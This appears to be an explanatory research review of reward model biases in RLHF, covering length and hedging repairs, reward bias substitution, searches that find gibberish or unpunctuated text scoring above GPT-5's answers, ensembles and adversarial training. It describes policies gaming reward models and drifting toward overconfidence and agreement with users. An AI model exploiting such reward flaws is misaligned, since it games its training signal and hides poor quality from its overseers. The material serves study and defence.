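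Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and 69.3% after removing the length, position and hedging biases together. Fein and colleagues show statistically that no repair lowers accuracy by more than five points on average. This limit is loose because the five best models on the leaderboard are only about five points apart.

### Why agreement resists the linear method

The same procedure fails for agreement with the user because the direction it finds includes both good and bad agreement. On MMLU, removing that direction reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 50.0% to 36.2%, but also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed the model's mistake from 82.6% to 37.2%. On math questions, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and useful corrections fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

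To see how the models represent these features, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' activations to distinguish two kinds of example. They then deleted the direction it used from the activations and trained another classifier. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

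In the AllenAI model, AUC for verbose versus concise solutions fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the linearly readable information about length. The results for hedging were similar. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B was a partial exception on length. Its AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which suggests that it represents length along several directions.

The first AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 when the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. A linear edit can't remove one and keep the other if the two are barely linearly separable in the activations.

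Model style falls in between, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85 before any deletion. Fein and colleagues argue that deleting one direction everywhere cannot fix this bias, because its effect on reward is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt. The classifier test is weaker evidence for this claim, since a single deletion brought AUC down to about 0.53 in four of the five models. Position in Skywork-Llama-8B also started at only 0.64, although the researchers count position among the simple biases. This low value is consistent with the repair's failure to help that model on multiple-choice questions.

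### A repair that passes the wrong test

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects the reward model's output scores and leaves its activations unchanged. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many responses, then subtracts from each response's score the curve's value at that response's length.

Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on AlpacaEval with five reward models. Across the pooled responses to all prompts, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by this measure the bias was almost gone.

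Best-of-n, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 100 to 120 words that all score 1, and another gets answers of 300 to 320 words that all score 3. Length has no effect within either prompt, but across the pooled data the score rises by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting this trend lowers the score of the longest answer to each prompt by 0.2 points relative to the shortest, so the correction introduces a bias against length.

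The next table shows the results when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The correlations are averages within prompts. The length-corrected win rates compare the repaired model's choices with the original model's.

| Reward model | Correlation: original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate: calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
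| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration left all four newer models biased against longer answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. On math problems, calibration instead left all five models favoring longer solutions, and the AllenAI model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

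Removing a direction did better. On AlpacaEval, it brought the length correlation close to zero, but it also made the AllenAI model choose worse answers. On math, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa gained 3.6 points. No other model moved by more than 0.2 points. Fein and colleagues also had to compute a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from math, so the developer may need suitable examples for each new kind of task.

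### When pressure moves to another feature

Suppressing one feature does not weaken the incentive to score highly, so the policy may start to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. From each score they subtracted

w · (number of tokens)/100,

with w set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained for 600 steps and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

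| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change, and the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their pre-RLHF levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

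Lamparth and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already scored confident answers higher. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, though. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and a policy that writes less may also be less accurate because it works through less of the problem before answering.

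The choice of reward model matters too. Skywork-Llama-8B has only a weak preference for longer answers on general prompts and scores them lower on math. Much of the length penalty may therefore have introduced a bias toward brevity instead of canceling an existing bias toward length. Still, a developer who checked only response length would have counted these runs as a success.

Length also correlates with agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement, although it did not measurably do so in the GRPO runs. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link between agreement and length.

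### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing policies optimized against the original and repaired rewards. They check whether true quality changes and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one shifts.

| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
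| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of prompts and responses can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof uses a simple example that describes each response by its length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. In the test set the three features are uncorrelated, so the repair subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. Any test on this set will confirm that length no longer affects the reward model's score.

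What the repair does to a policy depends on how the features go together in the reference policy's responses. If the features there follow a normal distribution with variance 1, removing length from the reward changes the optimized policy's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)/β,

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality)/β.

Suppose length is unrelated to confidence. The repair raises quality if length's correlation with quality is −0.5, because the policy's long responses tend to be bad, and lowers quality if the correlation is +0.5, because they tend to be good. If length also correlates with confidence, the result is one of the two outcomes in which another feature shifts. The test set, reward model and repair are the same in every case, so the test scores are too.

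The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests because it counts a shift in either direction. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls. If the correlation were reversed, confidence would rise, as it did in the GRPO runs, and the proof would still hold.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. It depends only on which response scores higher, while the optimized policy also depends on the size of the gap. For one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. At the same β, rewards about four times smaller weaken optimization roughly as much as quadrupling β would.

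Fixed tests can still help predict the outcome of optimization, although the theorem rules out certainty. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well each model worked under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. The theorem also depends on the test responses differing from what the reference policy writes. If they come from that policy, an evaluator can estimate the outcome by weighting each response by exp(r/β), but the estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

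Lamparth and colleagues prove that the repair can be classified by optimizing a policy against each version of the reward, then measuring true quality and the other spurious features on both policies' outputs. The result follows almost directly from their definitions. Applying it is difficult because someone has to measure true quality and list the features that might shift, and optimization can still exploit a feature missing from the list.

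They recommend running best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning with at least two unrelated reference policies. Developers should report length, confidence and agreement alongside correctness, and should measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's flaws. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too large, but if none does, the correction removed something useful.

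### How published repairs compare with this standard

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a successful repair. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These include the length balancing of Singhal and colleagues and, on re-testing, the calibration method and the removal of a linear direction. Another 12 found that quality improved after optimization but did not check a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of an optimized policy.

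None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence, the feature that shifted in the GRPO experiment. Some of the 12 repairs may well have worked cleanly despite the missing evidence, and most of these papers appeared before anyone had proposed the standard.

Tests of the linear method come closer than most to showing what optimization does after a bias is removed. Fein and colleagues tested the method with best-of-64 sampling on two tasks and five reward models. But one small language model wrote all the candidate answers, and they report only the length and quality of the chosen answers, so we don't know whether removing the length direction made those answers more confident or more agreeable.

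Weng and colleagues and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* both tested fully trained policies on benchmarks, so their length controls meet a different part of the standard. The benchmark scores are evidence of quality, but a policy could match them while expressing more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

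## Off-manifold vulnerabilities and how targeted search finds them

When researchers repair a length or hedging bias, they know which feature to check. They have no list of features to check for text unlike anything in the preference data, so they have to search for the errors, often by training another language model to produce text that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Why training leaves these scores open

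When the score is a weighted sum of activations, r = w · h + constant, a training step on one pair, with activations h_w for the winner and h_l for the loser, changes the weights by

change in w = step size · (1 − σ(gap)) · (h_w − h_l).

The weights move only along directions in which winners and losers differ. Suppose code fragments activate a direction that ordinary answers leave at zero. Every difference h_w − h_l is then zero along that direction, so its weight keeps its initial value. If that value is 0.1, a text that reaches 200 along the direction gains 20 points, and no training pair corrects this. In practice, training also changes the backbone, which can make such weights matter more or less, but those changes also come only from the training pairs.

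Reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary pairs can therefore diverge elsewhere. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked this divergence during RLHF on the summarization task by sampling summaries from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and it fell most when β was small and when the two models had different pretraining seeds.

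There are few enough one-token replies to test them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. That meant about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including code fragments, emoji and whitespace. A small Gemma-based model gave its top scores to sensible words such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". But it scored "pathologist" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Preference data is very unlikely to contain "pathologist" as a reply to this question, so the score presumably carries over from related words.

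The ten models ranked the tokens very differently, even models from the same developer. Christian and colleagues also found low scores for words for identity groups, and suggest that harmlessness training may have caused them. If so, the models had applied a pattern learned from labels to text that the labels never covered.

Checking every possible answer is impossible when answers are much longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers, and the gibberish that beat GPT-5 is about 2,000 tokens long.

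### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for any text that a reward model would score above a good answer. They dropped the requirement that the text be natural language, in two ways (versions A and B below), and removed the KL penalty. They then searched using reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback. They tested the results on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and compared each response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

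| Text | Llama-based model, mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, version A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, version B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Both targets are 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, and the Llama-based one is the one that gave the string of fragments a higher score than GPT-5's story. The two models' scores are not on a common scale, so they can only be compared within each model.

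The random sequences scored consistently low, so being unfamiliar is not enough for a high score. With the Llama-based model, the scores of the eight sequences for a prompt ranged on average only from −4.16 to −2.33, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 if the scores follow a normal distribution. GPT-5's average is more than 30 standard deviations above the random sequences' average, so drawing more random sequences has almost no chance of matching it.

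Dropping the natural-language requirement did not raise scores by itself either. Before any optimization, text from version B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, far below random tokens, and about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. Reinforcement learning produced the entire rise to +43.78 by finding particular patterns that the reward model happens to score highly.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the version A responses short and scored the beginnings. The average score stayed below GPT-5's for beginnings of up to 1,792 tokens. Including the last 256 tokens raised the average from about +7 to above +30, so the high score does not come from adding up small bonuses for each odd fragment. They conclude that the effect of these patterns depends on the length of the sequence. The training procedure may also have contributed, since it rewarded only complete responses and not their beginnings.

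Against the Qwen-based model, version B succeeded at least once on 94 of the 100 prompts. Of its 800 responses, 743 beat GPT-5's, so nearly every response to those 94 prompts succeeded. Success evidently depends on the prompt, perhaps because GPT-5's answers to the other six had unusually high scores.

### Readable answers that should lose

Bukharin and colleagues kept the text closer to ordinary language. They trained a policy to find responses that the target reward model scored above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scored very low. Unlike in standard RLHF, the policy didn't have to maximize the target model's score. It only had to keep that score above average, and the rest of the optimization went into widening the gap between the two models' scores.

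The first test used a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target model scores a response above average but the response's gold reward is almost two standard deviations below average. The search succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of held-out ones.

For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary optimization for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy. The resulting policy met the strict criterion on only 3% of training prompts and 1% of held-out ones. Its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Two older attacks, which swap in synonyms or change the writing style, never met the criterion. For their own search, the researchers kept the most promising of four attempts per prompt, but that can hardly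 explain a gap of 90 percentage points.

They then attacked three large public reward models. These models have no gold reward, so they used a looser criterion, under which an attack succeeds if the judge prefers the response that the reward model scored lower. The first three columns of percentages come from human judges, and the last two come from language models judging the results of the disagreement search.

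| Target | Synonym swaps | Ordinary over-optimization | Disagreement search | Same, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Same, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The standard errors imply that each human figure is based on only about 50 pairs, but the differences between methods are far larger than the noise. People rejected 83% of the responses that fooled Llama-Nemotron, while Llama 405B rejected only 24%, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such responses can fool language-model judges too, which would lead those judges to understate the problem.

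Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation.

Attacks found on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others. This is consistent with training that had not constrained these scores, since nothing would push separately trained models toward the same mistake. However, the evidence is weakened because the searches against the other two models used Llama-Nemotron as the second reward model, and so selected for text that it scored low. Only transfer in other directions, such as from Llama-Nemotron to Nemotron-4, is a fair test.

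### Between gibberish and ordinary text

A rough calculation suggests that these readable failures lie much closer to the reference policy's usual output than optimized gibberish does. If a 200-token answer has 20 places where the policy would add punctuation 95% of the time, leaving it out in all 20 makes the answer about 60 nats less probable, or 0.3 nats per token. A random token might have a probability of one in 100,000 where an ordinary one has one in three, a difference of about 10 nats per token. Repetition makes optimized gibberish easier to predict as it goes on, but it starts much further from the policy's usual output.

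Missing punctuation therefore counts as off-manifold, but only marginally. The reference policy rarely produces it, preference data seldom contain it, and a second reward model scores it low. The reward for repeating the prompt may instead come from an extrapolated correlation. Good answers usually reuse words from the question, so a reward model could learn that overlap predicts quality and apply that rule to a response that only repeats the question. When a long answer has nonsense in the middle, the reward for the ordinary text may outweigh any penalty for the nonsense.

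In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how much ordinary text had to change before a reward model misranked it. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that their reward models ranked correctly and edited each rejected answer to try to make it score above the preferred one. They dropped only the requirement that the edited answer keep its meaning. With edits limited to words that fit the context, they succeeded for 99.3% of rejected answers, after 49 edits on average.

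The researchers did not check whether each edited answer was still the worse one. Replacing dozens of words could occasionally correct a mistake, so the 99.3% may include some answers that deserved their new scores. As with random tokens, an untargeted change had little effect. Inserting an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer raised its score only 2.3% of the time.

### What an ensemble can detect

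If separately trained reward models make different mistakes on strange text, comparing their scores should expose the mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles, usually of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and

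mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose all five models score an ordinary answer at 2, while four score a strange answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 11. The strange answer has the higher mean, 3, so averaging selects it. Its lowest score is 1, and with a variance of 16 and λ = 0.5, its penalized score is 3 − 0.5 · 16 = −5. The ordinary answer scores 2 on both measures, so the two conservative rules select it. If all five models gave the strange answer 11, every rule would select the strange answer.

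Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

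Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining seed. On the summarization task, best-of-n selection with a single large reward model beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a bigger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 90% with the pretraining-seed ensemble.

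Under reinforcement learning, the bigger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, and it happened with the pretraining ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. But a separate language-model judge, not trained on the preference data, found more reward hacking than the bigger reward model did. A gold reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluates can share the errors it is meant to detect.

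The choice of gold reward may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used a reward model as the gold standard, so if that model gave long answers higher scores, an ensemble that did the same would count as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels for dialogue and summarization, then checked the outputs for unrequested changes. Even with an ensemble, lists became much more common and summaries doubled in length, because every member scored these changes highly.

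Disagreement thus identifies one kind of error. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. Squaring these figures shows that, with a straight-line fit, disagreement accounts for practically none of the variation in gold reward on ordinary responses and about half on adversarial ones. Penalizing disagreement throughout RLHF may therefore add noise to comparisons between ordinary responses. The adversarial responses came from a search for disagreement, so the −0.70 may not apply to other strange text. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the gibberish found on one reward model also fools another, so it is unclear how well an ensemble would catch it.

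*Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes examining the activations of a single reward model instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier then learns which changes in those features accompany a reversed preference. The classifier is trained on examples of reversals, so it may miss ones unlike those examples.

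### Training on what the search finds

In adversarial training, developers add the texts found by an attack to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with a response from the starting policy that had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran the attack on it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

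A thousand pairs can be enough for the same reason that about a hundred list pairs could create a formatting bias. If no other pair contains text without punctuation, none contradicts the new labels. A small number of pairs can therefore lower the score of a particular pattern, but we can infer little from this about other patterns. More than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on examples that are too similar.

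With the new reward models, RLHF ran for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The best policy was only slightly better than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was stability. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The method needs fewer human labels because it assumes that the adversarial response is always worse. In the attacks on public reward models, people agreed in 79 to 100% of cases. If the lower figure applied to the training pairs, about one in five added labels would be wrong.

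It also requires much more computing. A conventional RLHF run takes 224 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round trains another attack policy and another reward model, which adds another 224 hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) guided the search using only the reward model itself. They looked for readable bad answers that score too high and good answers that score too low. Ordinary attacks ignore underrated good answers because a policy gains nothing from them, but these errors can keep RLHF from reinforcing good behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the model fitted best, and added the failures to the training data with corrected labels.

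On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, repetition, misspellings or capitalized harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang recommend combining the method with others, and do not present it as a universal solution to reward hacking.

### How far the protection carries

When an attack stops working, the reward model may only have adapted to that attack. To test this, Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against several kinds of change, then tried every attack on each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. For the three editing attacks, the average number of edits is in parentheses, counting a failed attack as 512 edits.

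| Trained against | Simple character and word edits | Edits guided by the model's gradients | Words that fit the context | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
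| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined method uses all three, plus small changes to the numbers that represent each token. It made every attack harder, but 97% of the attacks with plausible words still succeeded. Training against gradient-guided edits, the usual approach for language models, helped much more against those edits than against attacks with plausible words.

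These success rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed many edits. They warn that a reward model can look more robust than it is when the attacker has a small budget. The same caution applies to Bukharin and colleagues' two-round result, because they repeated one attack and did not try the gibberish search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could train on their gibberish.

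Partial protection can still help in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against one with combined adversarial training. At β = 0.02, a language-model judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other in 39.9%, and the rest were ties. The policy preferred more often had also moved less from its starting point. They put the rewards on a common scale, so a smaller spread of scores at the start of training cannot explain the difference.

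Adversarial training based on disagreement also misses responses that both reward models overvalue, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The models do not disagree about these responses, so the search never turns them into training pairs. In the synthetic setting, policies trained against the repaired reward models produced responses that grew little in length, so some benefit may extend to familiar biases. But a preference that both models learned equally from the same labels would remain unchanged through every round.

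## Why ordinary optimization reaches inherited biases first

Researchers found high-scoring gibberish and high-scoring answers without punctuation with searches built to find them. RLHF maximizes the same kind of score, yet it mostly produces longer answers, more lists and more agreement with the user. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic test, ordinary optimization rarely found the kind of failure that a targeted search found on most prompts. Much of the difference probably arises because ordinary optimization starts from a policy that already writes readable text.

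### Reweighting what the reference policy writes

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution if the policy can be any distribution over responses:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an identity that holds for every policy π and shows why this one is the best:

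E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The left side is the objective, and only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

The trade-off is easier to see in logarithms:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Each point of reward adds 1/β nats to a response's log probability, or 2 nats at β = 0.5. A response the reference policy cannot produce stays at zero probability whatever its reward.

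Language models give almost every string some probability, so comparing groups of responses is more useful than comparing individual ones. Any single good answer is very improbable, but there are so many readable answers that together they make up nearly all of the reference policy's output.

### When a feature becomes more common

Let g be a number that describes some feature of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Theorem 1 of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia gives the exact change in the feature's average:

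average g under π* − average g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over the reference policy's responses. The feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to accompany high values of exp(r/β) in text the reference policy already writes. For a feature that each response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the share of reference responses that have the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) with and without it.

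Suppose 30% of responses contain a list, a list adds one point to the score, responses without a list score 0, and β is 0.5. Then m₀ = 1, m₁ = e² = 7.39 and Z = 2.92. The share with a list rises by 0.3 · 0.7 · 6.39/2.92 = 0.46, so 76% of the optimized policy's responses contain one.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, when β is large. If the covariance between the feature and the reward itself is positive on average over prompts, the feature becomes more common for every β above some threshold. The change is then approximately Cov(g, r)/β, which gives 0.42 in the example, close to the exact 0.46. For a yes-or-no feature on a single prompt, the direction of the change depends only on whether responses with the feature have a higher average reward than responses without it. The paper's theorems about raters trace this gap in average reward back to the labels.

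Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether best-of-n sampling shifts behavior in the predicted direction. They sorted prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then sampled from a policy that had not written the responses used for sorting. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. The same policy also agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training. This is weaker evidence because the PPO training may have used a different reward model.

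### What gibberish has to overcome

Suppose the example also includes a third kind of response, gibberish, which earns 26 points more than a response without a list. That is about the margin by which the best gibberish found by Zhang and colleagues beat GPT-5's answers. Suppose also that the reference policy produces such gibberish with a total probability of e^(−200). This is a high estimate, because at roughly 10 nats per random token, 200 nats corresponds to only 20 tokens, while the strings that beat GPT-5 were about 2,000 tokens long.

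| β | Responses with a list | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | e^(−187) |
| 0.5 | 76% | e^(−149) |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | e^(−74) |
| 0.13 | 99.7% | 0.15% |
| 0.125 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.12 | under 0.01% | 99.99% |

At β = 0.5, the 26 points add 52 nats, which leaves the gibberish far too improbable to matter. This remains true until β falls to about 0.13, when gibberish quickly becomes most of the output. By then, nearly every response already contains a list.

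The threshold follows from how much reward the policy gains per nat of divergence from the reference policy. Switching entirely to gibberish gains 26 points but requires 200 nats, or 0.13 points per nat, so it raises the penalized objective only when β is below about 0.13. Putting a list in every response gains 0.7 points on average and requires 1.2 nats, or 0.58 points per nat. The policy can also stop partway, and raising the share of responses with lists from 30% to 76% gains 0.46 points for 0.45 nats, so the first part of the change gains the most reward per nat.

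In this example, optimization reaches the inherited bias first because it offers more reward per nat. The same reasoning helps explain why a length penalty can move optimization to another readable feature, as with stated confidence in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. After length, other readable features usually offer the most reward per nat.

In practice, however, β is often well below 0.13. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a study of chat models trained to reason before answering, used 0.001. These values are not directly comparable because reward models use different scales. But at β = 0.001, a 26-point gain would offset the penalty on 26,000 nats, more than the 20,000 nats that 2,000 random tokens would add at 10 nats each.

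If that study's reward model also gives some gibberish 26 extra points, the optimal policy would write gibberish. The trained policies instead wrote longer answers with more bullet points. The formula shows which errors become worth exploiting first as β falls, but it doesn't explain why training at a very small β still produces readable text, which depends on how the optimizer searches.

### How far best-of-n can reach

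Best-of-n searches by drawing samples from the reference policy, and Theorem 3 describes the result exactly. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that score no higher than a given response. Then

change in average g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

Selecting the best of n responses multiplies a response's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of responses it outscores. This factor is at most n and depends only on the response's rank, not the size of its reward. If 30% of responses contain a list and all of them outscore the rest, the best of four contains a list with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same share as in the example with β = 0.5.

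The gibberish remains very unlikely even with 60,000 samples, which could multiply its probability by at most 60,000, or about e^11, from e^(−200) to e^(−189). Drawing one such response would take around e^200 samples, or roughly 10^87. A larger reward would not change this, because the gibberish has to appear among the samples before the reward model can score it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy. They describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around that policy. When the alternative is text as rare as the gibberish in the example, best-of-n is practically certain to exploit common biases first.

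Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update changes the policy that writes the next batch of responses. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior greatly.

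### Why reinforcement learning starts with common features

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy using responses it has just written. In its simplest form, the gradient for a prompt is

gradient = average over y drawn from π of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. A response that the policy doesn't sample has no direct effect on the update, even if the reward model would have given it an enormous score.

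Training runs draw few samples by this standard. The runs in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* lasted 120 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt. That makes about 61,000 responses spread over some 7,500 prompts, while Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n sample used roughly as many responses for a single prompt.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related limit that does not depend on the number of samples. For rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

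6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the response length and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The standard deviation is over the policy's own responses. In the example, before rescaling, lists alone give the reward a standard deviation of 0.46. Gibberish alone gives it about 10^(−42), despite its 26 points, because it is so rare. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each iteration.

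Razin and colleagues also observed the effect in experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two older language models. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward even though their average reward was low. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on those prompts only slightly. Brief supervised training beforehand helped, and on some datasets, doing this training on 1% of the prompts was enough to reach 96% of the reward obtained with all of them.

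That result suggests that supervised training could change the usual order by bringing bad responses, as well as good ones, within reach of reinforcement learning. A reference policy trained on data that include repeated strings or broken formatting would produce them more often, so reinforcement learning would be much more likely to find these high-scoring outputs.

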